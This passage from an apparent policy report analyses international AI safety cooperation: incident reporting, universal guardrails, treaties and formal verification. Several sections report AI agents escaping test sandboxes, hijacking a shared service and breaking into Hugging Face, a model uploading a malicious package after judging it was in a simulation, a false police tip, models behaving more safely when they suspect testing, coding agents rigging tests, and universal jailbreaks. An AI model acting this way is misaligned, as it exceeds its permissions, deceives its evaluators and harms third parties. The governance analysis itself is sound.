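The inquiry was also narrow. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, and nearly all the evidence came from a single week, although agents had been using message boards since May. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes that they had not agreed to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's own investigation and remedies were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR stated that no removals were important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

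METR took no payment, though it used roughly 400,000 dollars' worth of free access to OpenAI's models. More awkwardly, its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions. An investigator that depends on invitations can add a great deal, as METR did here, but it would be in a stronger position with a legal right of access.

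METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst of them. The Decoder reports that those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found only four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of "serious incidents" to national regulators. California requires frontier developers to report certain safety and security incidents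 to the state, and its law also creates a hotline for the public.

Elsewhere, much of the record is in public databases run by volunteers and nonprofits. Wei and Heim think these are a good first step, but the entries often lack the details engineers would need to prevent a repeat, partly because industry and government have not committed to the databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its own monitor. Its entry on the July incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. A monitor like this makes incidents easier to find, but it can't include what companies haven't disclosed.

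Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and medicine. They identify seven choices that any system has to make:

- whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold somebody accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it includes near misses and hazards, or only actual harm
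- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who, if anyone, knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action

Information about AI harm is likely to be scattered, so one reporting channel probably won't be enough. Wei and Heim compare AI with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies each have some of the information. A developer may know how its model behaved in a test, while a hospital or a school knows what happened to the people who used it. This favours the aggregate model, since each group can report things the others cannot see.

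### The ozone precedent

Blomquist and colleagues cite the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals as a precedent for aggregate efforts. The phase-out needed both the countries that produced the chemicals and those that consumed them. Countries are similarly divided in AI, where a few build advanced models and many only use them, and both groups have incidents to report.

The comparison fits badly in other respects. A tonne of a given chemical does the same damage whoever releases it, so governments could set targets in tonnes and measure their progress. The number of incident reports is a poor measure of progress because a hundred reports of one flaw may be worth little more than the first, and a single report of a new kind of failure may be worth more than all of them.

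Ozone-depleting chemicals are also easier to police than AI incidents. Factories and shipments are hard to hide, which made it practical for the ozone treaty to threaten trade restrictions. Outsiders can't see an incident that a company keeps quiet. A developer that reports nothing may be unusually safe, careless or secretive, and a treaty that punished countries for having few reports would get a lot of worthless ones. Industry could also replace the chemicals once, but the work of finding and reporting AI flaws continues because each new model may bring new ones.

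### Free riding

Under the aggregate model, developers are especially tempted to free-ride on incident reports. A developer that discloses an incident pays for the investigation and suffers the embarrassment, while its competitors learn the lesson for free. Anthropic's July search took a lot of staff time, but OpenAI's warning cost it nothing.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the same argument about preparing for emergencies. Everyone benefits, but the costs fall on the companies that have to slow down or keep staff and equipment in reserve. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a precise public commitment limits what they can do later.

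The most direct remedy is to require every developer to report, so that honest ones aren't at a disadvantage. Governments can also reward good behaviour. Mengesha suggests tying government contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation to the quality of a company's emergency plans.

Another possibility is to share findings only with those who contribute. According to Wei and Heim, organisations take part in investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board partly to gain access to what it learns. For AI, however, withholding a fix from a developer that doesn't contribute would leave its systems dangerous to everyone else. It would be safer to send the fix to every developer that needs it and give contributors earlier or more detailed access to the findings.

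### Silence for fear of penalties

Learning and accountability are conflicting goals for a reporting system. People will tell an investigator more if they expect no punishment, but victims and the public reasonably want companies to answer for serious harm. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely achieve both goals. A regulator that invites voluntary reports and then fines the people who send them will stop receiving reports.

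American aviation deals with this by separating incident reporting from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power over airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call this the gold standard for a voluntary system not run by a regulator. They add that regulators can be reluctant to invite reports, since a long list of accidents may reflect badly on them.

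An AI version could require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator and let employees report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot punish anyone. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have written a given report about a runway. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the details of an unreleased model could easily identify its developer. Sharing reports between countries would also require a recipient that rival governments trust.

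### Reports that don't match

In the most widely reported of Anthropic's later incidents, a minor one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

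Whether this was an "incident" depends on the definition, and Wei and Heim found no agreed definition as of July 2025. They would count it because they include near misses, but a law that covers only serious harm would probably leave it out. China's duty to report illegal content covers a different set of events, so adding up reports from several countries would give a meaningless total.

Since 2025, the OECD has offered a common framework of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, which countries can use alongside their own laws. Nuclear regulators also have the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification, which lets people in different countries understand an event's severity without first having to settle on terms. Mengesha warns that AI harms are harder to classify, because a single event may begin as a computer intrusion and end as a biological safety problem, and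 psychological harm can build up gradually. Countries could still agree on a few basic facts that every report must contain, such as which model was involved, what it did, which safeguards were on, and when somebody noticed.

The main grievance in Philadelphia was the delay. Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and published its report two days later. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the incident at two months and called it "unacceptable".

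International health rules require governments to pass on certain warnings within a fixed time, and a similar deadline could help here. But a deadline usually runs from when somebody notices a problem, so it does little about slow detection. Faster detection requires better monitoring. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

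### Warnings that nobody acts on

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were communicating through a shared software service, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

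After the service crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They removed the agents' access and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Testing resumed the next day, and agents then escaped through a different flaw in the same software. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI detected the intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

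More reports might not have helped, because people inside the company already had much of the information. The company lacked a person with the authority to stop the tests and a rule for when to stop them. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for what they would do if a given event occurred. The authority running the register could look for gaps and test the plans in drills. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

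A register of this kind would combine the aggregate model with the weakest-link model. Warnings can accumulate from many sources, but they protect people only if whoever controls the dangerous system responds, so one developer that ignores them can undo much of the benefit.

### Shared blind spots

Testers may also all miss the same flaws. Suppose that 20 of the 100 flaws never appear when a model detects a test, and that every tester uses tests the model can detect. Each tester still finds 30 flaws, but only among the other 80.

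| Number of testers | Flaws found if testers are independent | Flaws found if 20 are hidden from all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 66 | 60 |
| 10 | 97 | 79 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 |

An eleventh tester using the same methods would find, on average, less than one new flaw. A tester with the same 30% success rate but a method the model doesn't recognise would find about six.

This is a realistic worry. According to the Indian broker Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 openly considered in its reasoning whether it was in training or taking a test. Anthropic found that this had a moderate effect on the model's behaviour, which was generally safer when the model suspected it was under scrutiny. Anthropic did not think this had made it miss important problems, because it had also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real use.

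It is also dangerous for a model to mistake the real world for a test. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 first recognised that uploading a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026, and uploaded the package. 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so that it was available. A model that expects to be in a test may act recklessly in real use even if it behaves well in tests.

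Testers who use the same supplier can miss the same problems. Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If several national institutes bought their tests from one company, a single mistake could affect all of them, and their agreement would give false reassurance.

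Joint testing therefore needs a variety of methods more than a large number of tests. Funders could reserve part of the budget for methods that nobody else in the group uses, or for teams that haven't seen the others' tests. Incident reports from ordinary use are especially valuable because they don't depend on how a model behaves in a test.

### When everyone is responsible

The aggregate model shows the total contribution, but not who ought to contribute. The July incidents illustrate Blomquist and colleagues' concern that a shared duty could let leading developers escape responsibility. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed that the test machines were online. In OpenAI's case, agents exploited flaws in another company's software and used passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Several parties could have prevented some of the damage, but OpenAI had created the agents,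 set them to work with some safeguards off, and received the early warnings.

Anthropic handled this sensibly in principle. It described the causes without looking for an individual to blame, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That was voluntary, however, and another company could use the same list of contributing causes as an excuse.

Outside help may even lead a developer to do less. In the three-country example, when B contributes to the sum, A cuts its own effort by the same amount. A developer that expects a network of public institutes to find most of its models' flaws has a similar reason to save money on its own testing. Governments could prevent this by setting the developer's duties before outside testing begins, including how much testing it must do itself and how quickly it must fix the flaws others find.

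Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national rules, partly because this keeps responsibility clear. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to safety improvements within the United States before it contributed to international standards. They also point out that an international agreement may be a waste of time if a single organisation can carry out a measure alone. OpenAI, for example, stopped its tests after the alarm on 27 June without needing a treaty. International pooling is more useful for things that no developer can do alone, such as learning what has gone wrong at its competitors.

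## The weakest-link model: safety guardrails in every country

Pooled warnings are of little use if a careless developer ignores them. Under the weakest-link model, the priority is therefore to put basic guardrails in place in every country, starting where they are weakest. This priority makes sense if one careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster, even if some countries are more dangerous than others.

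### The case for a universal minimum

Adam Gleave (2025), who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking especially of misuse. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the model that is easiest to abuse, so it makes no difference how firmly the others refuse.

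The weakest-link argument is more extreme for an AI system that escapes human control, because a single such system might be enough to affect every country. If it could shut down rival projects, safer systems elsewhere would never get the chance to oppose it, and the outcome for everyone would depend on the developer that cared least about safety.

Chinese writers use a similar image, the "barrel effect", in which a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses it to argue that a gap in any one country's regulation could become a risk to the whole world. The conference is based in Beijing, and the study had one leader from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, so the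 two publications are not wholly independent support for the model.

Blomquist and colleagues draw a comparison with disease surveillance. It fits well because a country that reports no cases may simply not be looking. It fits less well on incentives. An outbreak usually harms the country where it begins, which gives that country a reason to watch for it, but a developer's home country might collect the profits from an unsafe model while most of the victims live elsewhere.

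The full argument needs five premises:

1. A single AI system could seriously harm people in every country.
2. Several developers could build or run such a system.
3. Careful developers could not prevent the harm or repair it afterwards.
4. Dangerous users and projects move to wherever guardrails are weakest.
5. Basic guardrails would greatly reduce the risk from a developer that lacks them.

An engineered pandemic or an AI system outside human control could plausibly cause worldwide harm. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is much less likely to do so, since it mostly harms the people who use the chatbot, and each country can regulate it for itself.

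Gleave was surprised by how many developers were near the frontier at the end of 2025, even though training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies had become more secretive. There were still only a dozen or so such companies, in a handful of countries. The phrase "every country" is reasonable for guardrails on the use of AI, but for now it overstates how many countries could produce a frontier model.

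The claim that dangerous activity moves to wherever guardrails are weakest matters most for misuse, because a user can switch models in minutes. A frontier developer that relocates has to move staff and find computing power and electricity, and accidents can happen without anyone moving. The most disputed premise is that careful developers could not protect everyone else. The weakest-link model fails for any risk where that premise is false.

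### Ten developers

In the softer version of the rule, every developer affects the outcome. Suppose there are ten developers, each with some chance of avoiding a disaster, and one disaster anywhere would ruin everybody. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten avoid disaster is the product of their separate chances.

| Ten developers | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|
| All at 99% | 90.4% |
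| Nine at 99.9%, one at 90% | 89.2% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 90% | 90.0% |
| Nine at 99.9%, one at 99% | 98.1% |

If nine developers' guardrails each have a 99.9% chance of holding and a tenth developer's have a 90% chance, making the nine perfect raises the chance that all ten hold by less than one percentage point, while bringing the tenth up to 99% raises it by almost nine points. A government that wanted to reduce the total risk should therefore spend its money on the weakest developer, even if that developer is in another country.

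This formula is closer to the aggregate model than it looks. When the risks are small, the total risk is close to the sum of the separate risks. That sum is 10% if all ten developers are at 99%, and 10.9% if nine are at 99.9% and one is at 90%. Removing one percentage point of risk from any developer lowers the total by about the same amount. The laggard matters most because it has nearly all the remaining risk, and because its first improvements are probably easy to make.

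The risk of disaster also rises with the number of developers. If twenty developers each had a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it would be only 82%. To get back to about 90%, each would have to halve its own risk. A standard that is strict enough today could become too lax just because more companies reach the frontier.

Misuse is closer to the strict minimum, because the attacker chooses the model. Suppose nine models comply with a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts and a tenth complies once in ten. An attacker who keeps asking the tenth has a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts. Reaching the same chance with any of the others would take about 2,300 attempts, which would give the company plenty of time to notice and close the account. Improving those nine models further would not stop an attacker who uses the tenth.

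### How far developers differ

It is hard to tell how much developers differ in safety. AI agents that write software sometimes alter the code so that it passes its tests without doing the job, and Gleave points out that customers can't see which models are more honest about whether they have finished a task. A comparison could hypothetically find that one company's agents cheat in 1% of runs and another's in 50%. The weakest link might also be a single model in a company's range, so ranking countries or even companies could miss it.

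Even a gap that wide would be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks the rules to finish a task may have neither the ability nor the tendency to cause a disaster. A weak model that cheats half the time could be less dangerous than a much stronger one that cheats once in a hundred runs. A short series of tests is also unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses. Nor does a cheating rate measure a company's ability to stop a thief from copying its model. The gap would at least suggest that the worse company could improve a lot, since a competitor had already done far better.

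Written commitments to guardrails are now common. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies in 2025 published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage risks as their models become more capable. More than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025, and 17 Chinese companies had made safety pledges of their own.

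The frameworks vary in what they require. Under the versions Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level, whereas Microsoft would require further review and mitigations at its own top levels. Most companies cover chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but fewer cover discrimination or the sexual exploitation of children. Some developers have committed to protecting their models from theft by criminal groups, while others have made no public promises about security.

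Little is known about whether any of this has a lasting effect. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks and no standard external audit. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some and neglected others. New laws in the EU, South Korea and California made some of these practices mandatory, but it was too early to judge their results.

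Even good guardrails can fail. Attacks that trick models into disobeying their developers succeeded less often in 2025 than in 2024, but still fairly often, and one project collected more than 60,000 successful examples. In 2025, Gleave's colleagues took no more than two weeks to find "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, even though the companies behind these models had added extra protection. Gleave still thinks the protection made attacks meaningfully harder in the most dangerous areas. Minimum guardrails in every country would probably slow attackers down in the same way, but would not stop all of them.

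### Ways to raise the minimum

The simplest proposal is a set of red lines, which are things no developer or government may do with AI. A red line might forbid a use, a capability or a kind of harm. The leaders of China and the United States agreed on something close to a red line in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Red lines are short and apply equally to everyone, and most countries could accept them without giving up much. But the World Internet Conference found that countries had not yet agreed on common red lines for AI safety. A careless state could also sign them and then ignore them unless somebody could detect and punish violations.

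Certification puts more pressure on states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. A state would have to meet international standards to be certified, and it would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each government would supervise its own companies, which is easier to accept than supervision by foreign regulators. A developer that moved to an uncertified country to avoid the rules would lose customers in all the certified ones.

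Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would impose requirements directly on developers. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to pass audits of the model, of the developer's security against theft and of its management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order the developer to pause if the risks were unacceptable, so a careless developer could not just pay a fine and continue.

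The number of links would depend on the threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ calculations to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would catch more of the dangerous projects, but inspectors would also have to deal with many harmless ones. As better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation, members would have to keep lowering the threshold, perhaps every few months.

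Some countries lack guardrails because they can't afford them or don't have the staff. Donors can help them build capacity by training regulators, paying for testing equipment and giving smaller states access to a regional safety institute. This help creates no binding obligations by itself, but it removes a common reason for non-compliance. The donor can also benefit, as in the three-country example, where A gained by paying for part of C's effort.

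Governments could also work through an existing diplomatic forum. The G20, a group of major economies, is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States, China and the EU. A compact between G20 members might cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. But the G20 measures on AI listed by the World Internet Conference are leaders' declarations from 2023 and 2024. Unless members wrote a compact into law or attached penalties to it, the least careful would face little more than embarrassment for breaking it.

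### The eradication of smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the best precedent for a successful weakest-link effort. As long as the virus survived in one country, travellers could carry it to any other, so every country had to keep vaccinating. In 1966, when smallpox was infecting more than ten million people a year, the World Health Assembly approved an intensified eradication campaign by only two votes.

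The campaign cost about 300 million dollars. Roughly a third came from abroad, and the affected countries paid the rest. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and staff, even though they were Cold War rivals. The campaign was a bargain for rich countries, since the United States alone had been spending about 150 million dollars a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had. Barrett estimated that the benefits of eradication were 159 times the cost.

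The last countries to eliminate smallpox were poor or at war. Ethiopia began its programme only in 1971, because its government was more concerned about malaria. Armed groups later kidnapped some vaccinators. The virus then survived among nomads in the border region between Ethiopia and Somalia. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali town of Merca, in October 1977. By then, every country's safety from smallpox depended on finding a few patients in one of the world's poorest places.

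Universal AI guardrails would be harder to achieve than smallpox eradication. Smallpox produced an obvious rash, had no animal host and could be prevented with a cheap vaccine that everyone knew was effective. No government thought that keeping the disease would help it overtake a rival. AI developers still disagree about which safeguards work, and some governments may see an advantage in doing without them.

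Eradication also had an end point, after which countries could stop vaccinating, whereas they would have to maintain AI guardrails for as long as anyone could build dangerous systems. Even eradication did not remove all the risk. In 1978 smallpox killed a woman who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, and the United States and Russia still keep stocks of the virus.

### States that refuse to join

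A government might stay out of an agreement because it doubts the danger, resents foreign supervision, or fears that its rivals will spend on military uses of AI while it spends on safety. Blomquist and colleagues note that states are especially reluctant to accept a body with authority over them. Under the strict weakest-link rule, one such refusal could make the agreement worthless.

Supporters can reply that a country's refusal to join matters only if that country could endanger others, and few can now. Members could also refuse to sell advanced chips to a holdout. Unlike ordinary trade sanctions, this would make the country less dangerous, because a developer that can't get enough chips can't train a large model. But it works only against a country that depends on members for chips. It would do little if the United States refused to join, and it would become less effective against China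 as China makes more of its own chips.

Gleave suggests relying less on agreement. No law requires developers to train their models on people's ratings of the models' answers, but almost all of them do, because their products would be worse otherwise. Gleave wants safety techniques that are good enough to spread in the same way. A method that makes a model more honest about whether it has finished a task could realistically do so, because customers would pay for it. Guardrails are less likely to spread this way if they mainly protect strangers, or if they make a model slower and more expensive to run.

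### Standards low enough for everyone

A treaty that every country must sign is likely to require only what the most reluctant country will accept. Suppose the developers in the earlier example agree to a minimum of 95%. If this raises the laggard from 90% to 95% and the other nine stay at 99.9%, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 89% to 94%. If the other nine treat 95% as sufficient and relax their precautions to match, the chance falls to 60%. A weak universal standard can therefore be worse than none if careful developers use it as an excuse to do less.

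One safeguard is to state that the standard is a minimum and let countries demand more at home. Another is to start with a modest agreement that members can strengthen. Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention, in which states first accept broad obligations and then negotiate detailed protocols. Its advocates want the protocols and their deadlines listed at the start, so that states do not stop at the broad agreement.

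The best-known framework convention, on climate change, was followed by the Kyoto Protocol, which is not an encouraging precedent. A smaller group with strict rules and trade benefits might do better, as long as it includes the countries with frontier developers. Its members could admit other countries as they reach the standard, without lowering it.

### Compliance on paper

Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. An AI agreement without inspections could also include every country and have very little effect.

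Testing models would help, but the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Nobody can anticipate every way an AI system might cause harm, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A government could therefore truthfully report that its developers had passed every required test even though one of their models was dangerous.

Inspectors can examine a company's practices as well as its models. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear plants to read their procedures and interview staff about their attitude to safety. AI inspectors could check whether somebody has the power to stop a test, and whether employees believe they could raise a concern without losing their jobs. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help reveal problems that inspectors miss when a company has prepared for their visit.

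The smallpox campaign also checked governments' claims. An international commission would certify a country only after it had gone two years without a case despite active searches, and the campaign offered rewards to anyone who reported a case. But those inspectors knew exactly what to look for, while AI inspectors would be trying to judge the likelihood of something that may never have happened before.

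### Guardrails that users can remove

Once a company releases an open-weight model, anyone who has a copy can retrain it to ignore its guardrails. The company can't recall the copies or make users install an update. Websites can take the model down, which stops casual users, but determined users can get it elsewhere. A company could therefore comply with every rule on the day of release and still create a permanent weak link.

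Theft of a model's weights has a similar result, because the thief could remove the guardrails from a better model than any company had chosen to release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Any basic set of guardrails should therefore include security against theft.

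The most promising response is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that has never seen detailed virology papers is harder to turn into a virology assistant. According to Bengio and colleagues, this filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences that developers add later. It works better for a broad field than for a narrow kind of behaviour, and it also prevents some legitimate uses. It may not help much against dangers that arise from general skill, such as the ability to find flaws in software.

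Regulators could also require outside testing before release, including attempts to strip out the guardrails. Some would judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models. Under this approach, many releases that each add a little danger can together add a lot. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard, because once that developer has released a dangerous model, similar models add little further risk. Gleave prefers an absolute threshold. Every model above a certain level of danger would have to be made safe, and the threshold would rise only as society became better prepared.

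### How much to monitor

If a small group with an ordinary computer could endanger the world, enforcing guardrails everywhere could mean watching what everyone does on their computers. Many people would think this surveillance worse than the danger it was meant to prevent, and a government could easily use it against its critics.

For now, a less intrusive option is a treaty with a high computing threshold, under which inspectors would monitor only large data centres. This could work because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and which inspectors can count. Devices in the chips might one day confirm what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing all the details, although Bengio and colleagues caution that such mechanisms can't detect every threat.

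This protects privacy only while dangerous models need large data centres. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who watch data centres would miss somebody using a downloaded model at home. Where that is the main danger, it may be better to guard the attacker's next step. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. Screening is also a weakest-link problem, since an attacker would look for a supplier that didn't do it, but there are far fewer DNA suppliers than computers.

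### Who pays

Poorer countries have good reason to be wary of universal rules. Few of them build advanced AI, yet they could face compliance costs and slower access to a technology they need for development. They have also had little say so far. The World Internet Conference cites a United Nations count showing that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major initiatives on AI governance, while 118 took part in none. The conference adds that, relative to average incomes, AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries.

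Climate negotiators faced the same complaint from developing countries, which feared that limits on emissions would prevent them from industrialising as richer countries had. The 1992 climate convention addressed this with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country shares the duty to protect the climate, but those that have contributed more to the problem and are better able to address it must do more.

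The principle is awkward under a weakest-link model, because any country with an exemption might become the weakest link. The ozone treaty offers a better pattern than Kyoto. It eventually applied the same limits to every country, but developing countries got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals and a fund, set up by richer members, to cover their additional costs.

An AI agreement could base each country's duties on what it does with AI. Any country with a frontier developer, rich or poor, would have to meet the full standard. A country that only uses AI would have lighter duties, such as monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents, and could get help with both. The World Internet Conference suggests AI development funds run through the World Bank and regional banks, with debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. It also wants the countries that lead in AI to assess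 the risks of their own frontier models, and the people affected by those models to keep the right to supervise.

Money alone would not answer the complaint that rich countries write the rules. Blomquist and colleagues note that critics of climate agreements have seen them as a means of economic control, and that a promise of future abundance from AI is unlikely to satisfy governments that have no say in decisions now. Fairness also matters for practical reasons under this model, because a government that can't afford to enforce a rule, or never believed in it, leaves a gap in the world's defences even if it has signed.

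## The best-shot model: one research breakthrough for everyone

Universal guardrails would cost poorer countries much less if someone else had already found a cheap way to make AI systems reliably safe. Under the best-shot model, that discovery is the main thing worth funding, because only one team has to succeed and everyone else can then copy the result. The argument is more convincing about finding such a method than about getting every developer to use it.

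### Discover once, copy many times

Suppose it costs $1 billion to find a method that makes AI systems reliably safe, and $5 million for a developer to apply it. If 12 frontier developers each had to find the method separately, they would spend $12.06 billion in total. If one developer found and published it, the total would be $1.06 billion, and a thirteenth developer would add only $5 million. A country with no AI researchers would get the same protection as the country that paid for the research.

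Research also avoids some of the politics of a treaty on guardrails, since a research team needs only money, computing power and good people. Collecting more incident reports can't replace research if today's training methods have a basic fault that nobody knows how to fix. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on a few key technical problems, while making sure the solutions can reach every country.

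They also draw on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members value a public good enough to provide it whatever anyone else does. The United States or China could easily be in this position. If a research programme cost $1 billion and reduced one country's expected losses by $5 billion, that country should pay for it even if all the others contributed nothing.

### The asteroid precedent

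The textbook example of a best-shot good is deflecting an asteroid. In September 2022, NASA tested this by flying its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the impact changed that time by 32 minutes, give or take two. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. The mission cost about 325 million dollars, nearly all of it paid by the United States.

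NASA could set a numerical target in advance and check within weeks whether it had been met, but nobody has a comparable target for AI safety. A method might work well for years and then fail on a more capable model, so people could be wrong about whether they had found the breakthrough.

Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that do nothing. An AI safety method protects people only from the systems it is applied to, so it is more like a vaccine. One laboratory can discover a vaccine for everyone, but people in every country still have to be vaccinated.

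Partial adoption could still do a lot of good. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method cuts this to 0.1%. Without the method, the chance that all ten avoid disaster is 35%. It rises to 89% if nine of them adopt the method and to 99% if all ten do.

### What a proof would guarantee

Formal verification is one of the two candidates for a breakthrough that Blomquist and colleagues name. It starts from a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do. A proof that the program meets its specification can cover every possible input, while testing tries only some of them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step of the proof.

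Until recently this was extremely laborious. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the computer scientist Donaldson (2026) gives the example of seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its engineers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. But Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack by expert testers in an American military research programme, including on a manned helicopter.

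For AI, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists guarantees about a model's surroundings. Engineers might prove that an agent can act only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, or that limits on taking data out always hold. A verified test environment might have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since they escaped through software flaws. Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding, so a proof that assumed a closed network might not have helped there.

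The other candidate is a guarantee of robustness. A system that gives output f(x) on input x is provably robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within some distance ε of x. For a system that recognises road signs, this could mean that no change to the picture smaller than ε will make it mistake a stop sign for something else.

This kind of guarantee is much harder to obtain for a chatbot. An attacker can rewrite a dangerous request in different words, so a guarantee about small changes to the text gives little protection. Engineers would need a guarantee that covered every request with the same meaning, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "same meaning". A robust system can also be consistently wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether the output changes.

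### Cheaper proofs and vague specifications

AI has made formal proofs far easier to produce. Donaldson thinks the frontier models of late 2025 were a step change. He had never used the proof assistant Lean, but with a model's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs protocols for keeping networked computers in agreement and proves in Lean that the protocols are safe. Such work often took people several months. Nobody has to trust the AI, because Lean rejects any proof that is wrong.

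In that project, however, experts had defined the safety properties beforehand. Donaldson warns that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. Proofs have become easier to produce, but it is still hard to state exactly what counts as harm. "No two computers ever accept different values" is an exact statement, but "the model never helps anybody make a weapon" isn't, because it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

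In a new project, Donaldson and his collaborators want to verify the software that runs language models for millions of users. They can check it against an exact specification, because a model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could establish that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the model is safe.

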